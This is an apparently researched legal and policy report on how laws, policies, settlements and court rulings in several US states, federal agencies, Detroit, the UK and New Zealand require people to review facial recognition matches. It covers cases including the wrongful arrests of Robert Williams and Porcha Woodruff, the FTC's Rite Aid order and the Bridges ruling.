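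Maryland police agencies may use facial recognition only in accordance with the state's model policy, the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). The policy requires an individual "authorized to use facial recognition technology" to independently verify all leads, but it doesn't say that this must be someone other than the person who found the lead. An agency that let analysts verify leads they found themselves could claim to be following it.

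A more serious problem is the timing of the training. The Maryland Code's *Criminal Procedure § 2-505* requires the verifier to have completed a course that the Department of Public Safety and Correctional Services administers, and authorised users to repeat it every year. The duty to verify took effect on 1 October 2024, but *Criminal Procedure § 2-506* gave the department until 30 June 2026 to develop the course. For up to 21 months, the law therefore required a qualification that the state did not yet have to offer.

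Before the bill became law, the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2024) pointed out the gap between the two dates. It assumed that the department would close the gap by creating the course in the first year, and budgeted about $443,000 and five staff. Five months after the deadline, public evidence that the course exists is hard to find.

Without the course, a literal reading of section 2-503 bars police from using face recognition results at all, because nobody has completed the training required to verify a result and an unverified result cannot be used for any purpose. The Security Industry Association's *Nation’s Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) instead takes the duty of independent review to begin once the department administers the course. Legislators may well have expected this, since they otherwise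 passed a detailed law for a technology that police could not use. However, section 2-503 contains no such delay, and this reading lets the department postpone the safeguard indefinitely by not producing the course.

The model policy works around the problem by accepting an "authorized" verifier and separately requiring users to have training in face comparison. Most Maryland cases therefore probably have a reviewer of some competence. But a policy can't amend a statute, so a defendant whose case began with a search in 2025 has a respectable argument that no qualified person verified it.

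The department must evaluate whether relevant proficiency tests are available, but the law does not require the verifier to take one. A 2023 bill that failed in the Maryland General Assembly would have made proficiency testing mandatory for the verifier.

Maryland does provide remedies. A person can sue a police agency to make it comply with the law, as the Department of Legislative Services notes. Prosecutors also may not introduce a result "generated" in violation of section 2-503, or any evidence that police derived from it. If this ban applies to unverified results, the penalty is severe, because the section has no exception for a missing verification. After other breaches, such as searching for a crime not on the permitted list, a court may sometimes admit derived evidence.

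A prosecutor would answer that the rule doesn't cover an unverified result, because the software generated it lawfully and the breach came later, when a detective used it without verification. That argument fits the word "generated" but would leave one of the law's main safeguards without any sanction in court. A judge could reasonably accept or reject it.

### Other states

States have also set limits on police face recognition beyond the four statutes. The Security Industry Association counted Maryland as the thirteenth state to set some, but many such limits concern warrants or the crimes that justify a search rather than the reviewer. According to the association's *Maryland Set to Enact Nation’s Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use* (2024), Alabama has had uniform standards for its agencies since March 2023, and Virginia requires agencies using the technology to adopt a model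 policy from the State Police.

Virginia requires a check but leaves the details to the police. Its 2022 law required the State Police to include procedures for a secondary examiner to confirm initial findings. It also made it a misdemeanour for an operator to violate the agency's policy. That penalty does not directly help a person whom police wrongly identified. Maryland's rule on evidence does help the defendant, but it does not penalise the operator.

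### Federal agencies: policies that can change

Federal agencies have no comparable statute. Guidance from the Departments of Justice (DOJ) and Homeland Security (DHS) recommends that police manually review the top results on a candidate list before focusing on one person, and that they treat the result only as an investigative lead. These best practices cover federal, state and local forces but are not legally binding. The FBI has long taken a similar approach with its own face database.

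DHS, which runs the main immigration agencies, adopted a department-wide directive on face recognition in September 2023. HSToday reported that the directive barred officials from using an identification as the sole basis for enforcement. It also required human face examiners to review potential matches before any enforcement action. None of the four states requires reviewers to be that highly qualified.

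It is unclear whether that directive is still in force. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes from website directive on face recognition and face capture technologies* reports that the directive was on the department's website on 14 February 2025 and was removed soon afterwards. Removing a directive from a website doesn't repeal it, but Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy* reports that staff of the federal privacy oversight board could not get the department to clarify whether it still applied.

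A second directive, from January 2025, covers AI in general and forbids staff to rely on AI output as the sole basis for law enforcement or civil enforcement action, according to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*. It restricts how staff reach a decision but does not require anyone to compare two faces.

DHS revised that directive in September 2026. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that most of the text stayed the same, so the limit probably survives. The revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the list of prohibited uses. A waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, but Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, points out that it needs no review by the privacy or civil rights offices,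 no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. The EU exemption from the two-person rule, by contrast, must rest on a judgement in EU or national law.

The White House budget office also sets rules for AI that it classes as high-impact. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), agencies using such a system must test it before deployment, train its users, build in fail-safes and provide a way to appeal. They had to comply by 3 April 2026 or safely discontinue the system.

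Human review can affect whether these rules apply. A system is high-impact if its output can serve as a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Just Security, discussing an earlier DHS inventory under a similar standard, found that the department often seemed to conclude that a tool did not affect rights if a human reviewed its output. Under that reasoning, even a nominal check can exempt a system from the testing and training requirements, so nobody has to find out whether the check works.

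FedScoop reports that in 2026 DHS removed the high-impact label from a visa database whose face recognition helps officers detect fraud. DHS reasoned that the output is not a principal basis for any decision. That may be correct for a tool that officers use only to find records, but it depends on how much weight they give the results in practice.

### Face matching on immigration officers' phones

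Since May 2025, officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have used an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the field. An officer photographs someone's face, and the app sends the image to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose system searches for a match. If it finds none, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints and search those, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. ICE had used the app in the field 100,000 times by February 2026.

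Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that the app draws on government databases holding more than 1.2 billion face images. A search on that scale is more likely to return close lookalikes, and the officer is photographing someone on the street who may not cooperate.

The officer who took the photograph is the reviewer. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) states that the system returns "possible matches" with biographic information, and that the app only displays CBP's results to ICE users. The description does not mention a face examiner who checks results before they reach the phone, or a second officer. The same officer chooses whom to scan, judges the result and decides what to do next, while the scanned person is present. Utah's law divides those tasks between a police force and at least two employees outside it.

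In January 2026, eight months after the app's launch, the inventory still listed ICE's impact assessment, fail-safe and appeal process for it as in progress. MeriTalk reported that DHS was also still working to set up sufficient and periodic training for operators. Even Washington State's undemanding law requires a reviewer to have some training. DHS missed the April deadline for showing that its high-impact systems met the budget office's requirements, and in July it posted an updated inventory that filled in most of the gaps across the department. It may have done some of the work earlier without publishing it. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) describes officers still using the app in June.

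Privacy review was also limited. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025), from a group of civil liberties organisations, complained that ICE had not done a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app. Techdirt's *ICE, CBP Knew Facial Recognition App Couldn’t Do What DHS Says* quotes a WIRED investigation that found DHS had dismantled its central privacy reviews and removed department-wide limits on face recognition before approving the app. WIRED also reported that the app does not verify anyone's identity, which is consistent with the inventory's phrase "possible matches".

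Some officials appear to treat the result differently. ACLU of Maine quotes Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, as saying that ICE officials called an apparent match a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to Thompson, they also said that an officer may ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate. This is one politician's report of what officials told the committee, and ICE may dispute it. If it is accurate, the officer's review is close to worthless, because the officer may disregard a birth certificate or other independent evidence that could expose a false match.

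Cox notes that the app misidentified one woman twice and that officers have used it on American citizens.

Local police have had access to similar tools. Under 287(g) agreements, local officers carry out some immigration enforcement for ICE. In November 2025, CBP launched an app for these officers called Mobile Identify, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. After a scan, it displayed an instruction either to contact ICE to detain the person or to let the person go. An officer who receives only an instruction has no pair of faces to compare, so even a well-trained officer can't check the match. CBP made the app available only until December 2025, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet*.

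ICE launched another version for local officers, the Task Force Module, in September 2025. Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* on a DHS document that sets out plans to issue the technology to local police. More than a thousand agencies could receive it, according to Cox. The officer photographs a face, and the system checks it against what the privacy document calls a "targeting hotlist", according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. It remains unclear how ICE would train these officers or whether anyone could challenge a wrong match.

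State review laws will not reliably fill that gap. Maryland's verification duty covers criminal investigations, but immigration status is mostly a civil matter. Colorado exempts agencies that use face recognition in partnership with a federal agency to comply with federal law. Utah's rule is the clearest. It bars government bodies from using face recognition for civil immigration violations. A Utah deputy who scanned a driver's face to check immigration status would seem to break that rule, unless the federal authority behind the 287(g) agreement overrides state law.

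House Democrats have proposed a bill that would limit Mobile Fortify and Mobile Identify to identifying people at ports of entry and stop DHS from sharing them with other police forces. It would also require department-wide standards for their use. An officer at a port of entry usually has the traveller's documents to compare with the result, and can send a doubtful case to a colleague before deciding.

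## The Detroit settlement and other enforcement terms

The most detailed American procedure for reviewing a face recognition match comes from Robert Williams's lawsuit against Detroit over his wrongful arrest. The city settled in June 2024 by agreeing to rules for every stage from the search to the arrest, which a federal court can enforce until June 2028. Detroit had previously used a simpler procedure that required three people to approve each match, and police arrested an innocent woman under it.

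### How Detroit police came to arrest Robert Williams

In 2018 a shoplifter took several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The ACLU, which represented Williams, says in *Williams v. City of Detroit* that police took a blurry still from the shop's surveillance video and sent it to the Michigan State Police for a search. In that search, an analyst picked Williams's expired driving licence photograph from a candidate list.

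Detroit police then put Williams's photograph in a lineup and showed it to a loss-prevention contractor who worked for Shinola. The contractor, who had not been in the shop on the day of the theft and knew the thief only from the same poor footage, picked Williams. A detective applied for an arrest warrant and, according to the ACLU, left out facts that would have shown the magistrate that neither identification was reliable. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours.

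The first human check to fail was the analyst's comparison of the two faces. The lineup did not add a second check, because the contractor had no memory of the thief and could only repeat the analyst's task of comparing photographs with the footage. The magistrate might have provided another check, but couldn't weigh facts that the detective had left out.

One investigator noticed the problem, but too late to prevent the arrest. James Craig, then the police chief, said the third investigator on the case found the video too unclear, disliked the case as a whole and told the prosecutor's office, according to iNFOnews' *Detroit says ‘shoddy’ work led to arrest tied to technology*. Prosecutors dropped the charges. Craig blamed the investigation and said the technology had nothing to do with it, but the technology had supplied the wrong face. A more sceptical detective could still have stopped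 the case at several points.

### Three sign-offs and the arrest of Porcha Woodruff

Detroit police say they tightened their rules long before the settlement. In a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all*, the department said that after the Williams case it adopted a face recognition policy requiring "three independent sign offs" before investigators could use a match. BridgeDetroit, a local news site, dates the first policy to 2019, before Williams's arrest but apparently after the search that led to it. If that date is right, the department had a safeguard when officers went to his house but had not applied it to the leads it was already pursuing.

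A policy was in force when police arrested Porcha Woodruff on 16 February 2023. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), which supported her later lawsuit, cites a version dated two months earlier. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes the investigation. A man reported a carjacking at gunpoint and suspected that a woman he had spent time with that day was involved. The detective, LaShauntia Oliver, took stills of the woman from a petrol station's video and requested a search, which returned 73 candidates. Investigator Nathan Howell narrowed them to Woodruff, a crime analyst peer-reviewed his choice, and the unit's executive manager confirmed it.

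All three accepted a match from a poor image. The woman in the still wore a hat that hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline, and the ACLU says she was looking to the side.

Police also had evidence that pointed to someone else. On the day of the search, the victim told Oliver that the woman's name was Trinidad. Officers had meanwhile caught a man driving the stolen car, and when they showed him a picture of the woman, he gave the same name and said he was Facebook friends with her. The next day the victim picked Woodruff from a photo lineup. Oliver then looked at Woodruff's criminal record, which mentioned a tattoo on her upper right arm. Oliver had seen no such tattoo in the video, but she requested a warrant without mentioning the discrepancy. A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved the warrant.

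Oliver realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff in custody, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman in the video did not appear to be. Oliver testified that she could not disregard a valid warrant, and the magistrate told her that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss it. Woodruff left custody on bond that evening and went to a hospital, where staff treated her for contractions. The prosecutor's office dropped the charges on 7 March, saying that the victim had not appeared in court, according to Insurance Journal (2023). A count of wrongful identifications based on prosecutors' stated reasons would therefore miss this case.

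Woodruff's arrest shows that three approvals can all fail in the same case, but it doesn't show why they did. Judge Judith Levy found no evidence in the record of how Howell narrowed 73 faces to one, and no solid evidence of his or the analyst's training. The analyst was reviewing a choice Howell had already made and presumably knew what it was. If so, calling the sign-offs "independent" overstates how separate they were.

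One failure is also little evidence of how many false matches the reviewers caught. BridgeDetroit reports that 60% of Detroit's 115 search requests in 2020 produced a possible match. In the other 40%, reviewers may have rejected false leads, or the first examiner may have found nobody suitable. The department would have to publish how many leads a second or third reviewer rejected for anyone to know.

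Woodruff sued Oliver and lost in August 2025. Levy held that the warrant was valid on its face and that Woodruff had not shown that Oliver lied or recklessly left out anything material. Omitting the tattoo may have been negligent, but negligence was not enough. Levy found the ACLU's criticisms of face recognition compelling, including its evidence that human review may miss errors or even make them worse. But the court did not rule on the ACLU's argument that the match tainted the lineup, because Woodruff had declined to adopt it. Levy added that Oliver would probably have been protected anyway by qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless earlier law gave them fair warning that their conduct was unconstitutional.

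Woodruff planned to appeal, her lawyer said (Insurance Journal, 2025). As the ruling stands, Woodruff has no remedy for the three failed reviews. Her claim was against the detective who relied on the match, and a detective who trusts colleagues' approval can often say she acted in good faith.

The department acted before the courts did. In August 2023, the week after Woodruff sued, Craig's successor, James White, ordered that witnesses see lineup photographs one at a time and that supervisors find an independent basis for suspecting someone before a lineup, BridgeDetroit reported. He also required two captains to review warrants in face recognition cases and barred lineups from including images derived from face recognition.

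The ban on using the image from the search in a lineup would not have helped Woodruff, because police used a different photograph of her, a 2015 mugshot. A witness can mistake a lookalike for the culprit from any photograph. The requirement for an independent basis is much more useful, because police must have a reason other than the match to suspect the person.

### The 2024 settlement as a procedure

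The settlement took over White's main changes and added to them. The agreement, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), commits the city to two police directives, one on face recognition and one on lineups. Together they take a case through the following steps:

1. A detective who has completed face recognition training sends a still image to the department's Crime Intelligence Unit. The crime must be a robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion, which means breaking into a home while armed or while someone else is there.
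2. An examiner completes a vetting form that records the crime, the role police suspect the person in the image of playing, and the quality of the image. The unit must refuse the search if police have no reasonable suspicion that the person had a role or if the image is unsuitable.
3. The examiner searches a database that includes arrest photographs and may select one person as a lead. Asking the state police to search their own database requires a supervisor's approval.
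4. A second examiner and a supervisor review the lead, and all three people must sign it.
5. The unit sends the detective a report with a warning in capital letters that the lead is not a positive identification.
6. Before a photo lineup, a supervisor ensures that reliable evidence other than the lead connects the suspect to the crime.
7. Before an arrest or a warrant request, police must have additional independent and reliable evidence. A lead combined with a lineup identification is not enough.
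8. The detective's commanding officer and the commanding officer of Investigative Operations both approve the arrest or warrant request in writing.

The lineup directive also requires the witness to have seen the offender in person, which would have excluded the Shinola contractor. The officer who shows the photographs must not know which person is the suspect, and nobody may tell the witness that police used face recognition. The witness also records how confident they are.

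The two Detroit cases give a rough test of which terms matter most. The answers below assume that officers would have followed each term properly.

| Settlement term | Would it have stopped the Williams arrest? | Would it have stopped the Woodruff arrest? |
|---|---|---|
| Search only for listed crimes | Yes, shoplifting is not listed | No, robbery is listed |
| Refuse unsuitable images | Possibly | Possibly |
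| Two examiners and a supervisor sign | Unclear | No, three people approved the match |
| Witness saw the offender in person | Yes | No, the victim had |
| Other evidence before a lineup | Yes | Probably |
| Further evidence before arrest | Yes | Probably |
| Two commanders approve | Possibly | Possibly |

The evidence requirements are the only terms likely to have prevented both arrests, and they don't depend on anyone's skill at comparing faces. According to the ACLU, police had no evidence against Woodruff except the lead and the lineup. A detective looking for other evidence might have pursued the name Trinidad.

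The report to the detective (step 5) is useful for more than its warning. Police forces have long printed such warnings, and the ACLU of Maryland argues that they do not prevent wrongful arrests unless the policy also explains what counts as independent evidence. Detroit's report must also include the probe image, before and after any editing, and list the features that make it unreliable. It must give the date of the matching photograph, and the number and dates of any other photographs of the same person in the database. In Williams's case, that would have revealed a more recent photograph that the search had missed. The report must also warn that any result is false if the real suspect has no photograph in the database.

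The detective must attach this report to any warrant request that names the person, so the magistrate can see the weaknesses. If prosecutors file charges, police must give them the report and the vetting form. The settlement only requires police to inform the prosecutor about the use of face recognition, and the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* says the information "may be available" to the defence. Michigan Public reported a stronger requirement, that police and prosecutors must inform defence lawyers.

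The directive covers the image comparison itself in less detail. It sets no minimum resolution for a probe image, so the examiner decides what is "unsuitable". The second examiner may know the first one's choice and doesn't have to see the rest of the candidate list. All three people must sign, so one refusal should stop a lead, as it does in Utah, but no rule prevents the first examiner from taking the lead to a colleague who is more likely to approve it.

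The settlement's training programme is mainly for detectives and other officers. It covers how the software works, why a match is not an identification, and the evidence that face recognition is less accurate for people with darker skin. Examiners need "required training" to access the system, but the agreement does not define this training or require a test of whether they can tell similar faces apart. This is a serious omission, given how little the Woodruff record contains about the examiners' skills.

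The commanders' approval could also become a formality. The form has boxes for further evidence, including a DNA match, a fingerprint hit, phone records, witness statements and "other". Each commander ticks "approved" or "denied" and signs. The signature does not show whether the commander read the case file or looked only at the ticked boxes.

### Enforcement, the audit and events since

The settlement makes Detroit's rules, previously internal policy, enforceable in court for four years from 28 June 2024. Any party can ask the judge to act on a breach, and the judge can order the city to comply or award costs and legal fees. A person wrongly arrested in the future would not be a party, so they would probably have to persuade Williams and his lawyers to bring the motion. The face recognition directive treats any violation as major misconduct and sets dismissal as the penalty, which may make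 supervisors hesitate to report small breaches.

The agreement also bars the city from weakening the two directives during the four years. The ban covers protections that the department added or changed after Williams sued in April 2021. It specifically bars the city from reducing the number of supervisory officers who approve an investigative step or a warrant request, dropping the evidence required before a lineup, or putting a face recognition image in a lineup. If the city proposes a change to either directive, it must send the proposal to the ACLU's Michigan fund, and the Board of Police Commissioners, a civilian oversight body, must approve it.

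The second examiner's review may be less secure. An examiner is not necessarily a supervisory officer, and if the three sign-offs date from 2019 or 2020, they are older than the protections that the ban covers. The city could argue that it is free to ask the board to remove that review. The ACLU would surely object that the city agreed to implement the whole directive, and a judge might well agree.

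Police must report weekly to the board on the number of searches, the crimes involved, how many searches produced a lead, and any confirmed violations of the policy. In 2026 the department referred to monthly reports, which may be loose wording or a lapse. An annual report must evaluate how useful the technology has been and list relevant lawsuits. Neither report has to include how often the second examiner or the supervisor rejected a lead, or how many approved leads turned out to be wrong, so the board can't tell from the required figures whether the reviewers catch mistakes.

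The settlement required an audit of past cases within 180 days, or by about the end of 2024. The department's own Civil Rights Division had to find every case from 22 February 2017 to 10 August 2023 in which a face recognition lead preceded an arrest or a warrant. For each case, it had to establish whether police used a lineup and whether independent evidence supported the arrest or warrant. If no independent evidence did, the department had to notify the prosecutor. The settlement did not require the division to check whether examiners had matched the right person, or require the department to publish the audit.

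In April 2026 a police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete but could not immediately provide a summary. The department does not appear to have published the findings since. It is still unknown how many other people the police arrested on a lead and a lineup alone, or whether any prosecutor reopened a case as a result.

Detroit police have almost stopped using face recognition since the settlement. According to BridgeDetroit, they ran about 100 searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, and only one of the nine produced a lead. The department attributes the fall to the stricter policy. The low number of leads might mean that examiners have become more cautious, but nine searches are too few to tell. The department has no figures on how many leads ended in an arrest or a conviction.

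The settlement has therefore probably prevented more mistakes by discouraging searches than by improving reviews. This still benefits people who resemble a suspect, although police may also have missed some offenders. Ramis Wadood, a lawyer at the ACLU of Michigan, welcomed the decline but told BridgeDetroit that the number of searches should be zero. Williams had also wanted the police to stop using the technology, but he accepted the settlement and $300,000 (ABC News, *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*).

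Nobody appears to have asked the court to enforce the agreement so far. Another woman, LaDonna Crutchfield, sued Detroit and several officers in February 2025 over an arrest that she blames on face recognition. Police deny using it. The arrest could not have breached the agreement because it happened in January 2024, before the settlement.

Detroit's terms do not bind other police departments, even those in Michigan that use the state police's face recognition system. In December 2024 the ACLU knew of no other department with equal protections. Two other wrongful arrest suits, by Michael Oliver in Detroit and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, had ended in settlements by then. No police settlement from 2025 or 2026 with comparable review terms seems to be public. By April 2026 the ACLU had counted at least 14 publicly known wrongful arrests after false matches.

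### Rite Aid: staff who acted on false alerts

The main American enforcement case about live face recognition is against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, accused the company of using the technology unfairly in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. Rite Aid had built a watchlist of people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. When a camera picked up someone who seemed to be on it, the system sent an alert to employees' phones. Employees then followed customers around the shop, searched them, told them to leave or called the police.

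The FTC alleged that thousands of these alerts were false. In one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops for a single person on the watchlist. In another incident, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Rite Aid said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations and described the system as a pilot in a limited number of shops.

An employee had to decide to act before any customer was followed, searched or thrown out, so Rite Aid could have said that a human reviewed its matches. The FTC objected that the company had not prepared employees to make that decision well. According to the complaint, Rite Aid added poor-quality images to the watchlist, did not test the system's accuracy and did not adequately train staff to expect false matches. It also did not properly track how often matches were false or what employees did about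 them. A later version of the system let employees report bad matches, and company policy required them to do so, but Rite Aid did not make sure that they did.

The resulting order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms it had developed from them. If it later used an automated biometric security system, it would have to test the system, train the staff who operated it and investigate customers' complaints. It would also have to notify people when it put them on a watchlist or acted against them because of a match. It would have to stop using the system if it could not control the risk of harm.

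The FTC's order against Rite Aid does not require a second reviewer, so an employee acting alone could still confront a customer. In that respect it is much weaker than Detroit's settlement. But the order required Rite Aid to find out whether its safeguards worked and to abandon the system if they didn't, whereas Detroit can keep using face recognition without measuring its examiners' errors. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, with more than three years left in its ban on using face recognition, so its staff never used the technology under the new requirements.

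## United Kingdom and New Zealand: duties from court rulings, data protection law and guidance

Neither the United Kingdom nor New Zealand has a statute on who must check a facial recognition match. General equality and data protection law, along with official guidance for British police, still give organisations reason to have a person review a match before acting on it. These sources contain much less detail than Detroit's settlement on how to compare two faces. A British appeal court has also ruled on whether a human check excuses the police from testing the software, a question the American statutes do not address.

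### Bridges: a human check does not answer a complaint of bias

South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, mostly at large public events. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, believed that the cameras had scanned him twice, and he challenged the practice in court.

The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) describes how a police officer operating the system checked each alert by comparing the face from the camera with the watchlist image. If the officer thought the two were different people, nothing more happened. Otherwise the officer could notify colleagues nearby, who might speak to the person or use a power to search or arrest. On one day in December 2017 the system raised ten alerts, two of them false. Officers did not intervene over one of the false alerts, which implies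 that they did over the other.

Under this arrangement, nobody would be stopped unless two people, at least one of them a police officer, had decided to act on the match. The judges who first heard the case in 2019 called this a "human failsafe" and counted it in the force's favour when they rejected Bridges's claim under the public sector equality duty. That duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

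The Court of Appeal disagreed. Its paragraph 185 begins: "We do not consider the 'human failsafe' is sufficient to discharge the PSED", meaning the equality duty. It gave three reasons:

- The duty concerns the process by which an authority reaches a decision, so a safeguard on the outcome doesn't satisfy it.
- People make mistakes too, especially when they identify someone they have never seen before. English judges have warned juries about this since the 1970s.
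- The check did not address Bridges's actual complaint, which was that the force had never found out whether its software might be biased.

The third reason is the most important for human review in general. Suppose a system raises 100 false alerts about members of one group and 10 about members of another group of the same size, and officers reject 70% of the false alerts in both. Thirty innocent people from the first group then face a stop, compared with three from the second. The reviewers have treated everyone alike and prevented most of the errors, but the ratio is still ten to one.

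Reviewers also cannot easily notice such a bias. One officer analysed 290 alerts from the force's deployments, of which 208 were false. Of the alerts about women, 82% were false, compared with 66% of those about men, and many of the false alerts about women involved two watchlist faces with unusually generic features. About 98% of both the true and the false alerts concerned people he classed as white north European. He concluded that he had seen no bias. The court said he had the wrong statistics because he didn't know how many people of each sex or ethnic group had walked past the cameras. Nobody could know this, because the system deleted the data of everyone who did not trigger an alert.

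The force therefore needed evidence from testing. The manufacturer would not release details of its training data for commercial reasons, but the court held that the police could not pass their own duty on to a supplier. The court found that the force had not taken reasonable steps to learn whether the software was biased, but it did not find that the software was biased.

*Bridges* did not itself impose a duty to review matches. The judgment quotes the closest thing to one, a statement in the government's 2013 Surveillance Camera Code of Practice that facial recognition "should always involve human intervention before decisions are taken that affect an individual adversely". Police forces in England and Wales must have regard to the code. Breaking it does not in itself make them liable, but a court may take the breach into account.

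### Who decides after an alert

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, published national guidance on live facial recognition in March 2022. The guidance calls the human check "adjudication". According to the College's *Terminology* (2022), the engagement officer, who would approach the person, makes the decision. The system operator also considers alerts, but only to help the engagement officer decide, and only "as needed".

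Two people will therefore often look at an alert, but the guidance does not require both to confirm it. An engagement officer could act on the alert alone, or overrule an operator who thought the faces were different. Neither would satisfy the EU's two-person rule, which doesn't bind British police.

The engagement officer must consider three kinds of factor that might have produced the alert. Subject factors include a head covering, a lowered gaze, and the person's sex or ethnicity. System factors include the algorithm, and environmental factors include rain, glare and dim light. This advice helps the officer judge when to distrust a match, but it doesn't cover which features of the two faces to compare. The definition of adjudication also sets no standard of certainty.

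A document published by the UK Parliament divides the officer's task into three decisions: whether the alert is reasonable, whether to engage with the person, and what action to take, if any. Separating them matters because a correct match may still give the police no reason to arrest the person. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). If all 86 identifications were right, 79 people were correctly matched but had done nothing that called for an arrest.

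The College uses "confirmed" differently from its usual sense for a match. An alert becomes a "confirmed true alert" only after an officer has spoken to the person and established who they are. A "false alert" is one the operator rejects from the images alone, and a "confirmed false alert" is one found to be wrong after officers have engaged with the person.

That last distinction could show how well reviewers catch errors, since every confirmed false alert is a mistake they missed. But the College calculates its false alert rate by adding the two kinds together and dividing by the number of people who passed the camera, so ten false alerts count the same whether officers dismissed them all or stopped ten innocent people. The guidance says that accuracy covers the technology and the human decision combined, but neither of its two measures depends on whether the human caught the error.

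*IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0*, the policy of the Home Office's Immigration Enforcement arm, copies the College's definition of adjudication word for word. All this guidance concerns live facial recognition. British forces also routinely search arrest photographs on the Police National Database after a crime, and the definition does not cover those searches.

### Thompson and Carlo: a lawful policy and an unwelcome stop

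London's Metropolitan Police has its own policy, and the High Court rejected a challenge to it in April 2026. Officers had stopped one of the claimants, a Black community worker named Shaun Thompson, near London Bridge in February 2024. Holgate and Farbey (2026) recount in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* that the system had matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. The brother was on bail, suspected of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson.

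Telling a man from his brother is about as hard as a reviewer's task gets, yet the officers did doubt that Thompson was the man they wanted. Their judgement of the images seems to have been reasonably good. Their mistake was to respond to that doubt by questioning him and making him prove his identity, when they could have let him go. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest.

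The Met replaced its policy in September 2024 and later paid Thompson to settle the part of the claim that concerned the stop. The new policy requires training for operators and engagement officers. It says an alert must not lead automatically to an engagement and should not by itself be treated as sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention. Under the policy, officers should make enough further enquiries to satisfy themselves that they have grounds.

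But the policy also states a "general expectation" that officers will engage with a person who triggers an alert, subject to adjudication and an assessment of risk. An officer who is unsure about a match may read this as a reason to approach the person and ask. That is defensible, since a short conversation can settle the question when comparing two photographs can't. However, it shifts the burden of resolving the doubt to the person stopped, who may feel, as Thompson did, that refusing to cooperate will make matters worse.

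Thompson and Silkie Carlo, of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the Met's new policy left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The court held that the policy's limits on locations and watchlists, its proportionality assessment and its chain of command were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. It did not decide whether the Met's reviewers are good enough. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate and brought no claim under the equality duty. *Bridges* therefore remains the main British authority on which failings a human check can't excuse.

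### Meaningful human involvement in data protection law

Data protection law restricts decisions made without people, so an organisation can avoid the restriction by properly involving a person. The UK inherited these rules from Article 22 of the EU's GDPR and rewrote them in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions took full effect on 5 February 2026.

Under the new Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which covers shops and most other organisations, a decision counts as solely automated unless there was "meaningful human involvement" in making it. The rules apply to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. For the police, the Data Protection Act 2018 uses the same test, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), but covers only decisions with adverse effects.

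*Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by Erskine-Fox of the law firm TLT, describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. Facial recognition benefits much less from this than, say, automated credit decisions, because the Act keeps a near-ban on solely automated significant decisions that use specially protected data, including biometric data used to identify someone. To make such a decision, a shop would normally need the customer's explicit consent or a legal basis that few shops have. The police need explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision. Meaningful human involvement is therefore the obvious way to comply for anyone who wants to act on a face match.

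The Act gives little detail on what makes human involvement meaningful. It requires organisations to consider how far they reached the decision by profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. This helps little with a face match, where the question is whether two pictures show the same person. Ministers can define by regulation which cases count as meaningful, and the data protection regulator opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026.

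Like Washington's statute, the British test applies to the decision as a whole, so a store manager might be meaningfully involved in ejecting a customer without checking the match. A regulator or court could read the test more strictly, since the decision to eject this customer depends almost entirely on who the customer is. It would then expect the manager to look at both images and to feel free to reject the alert.

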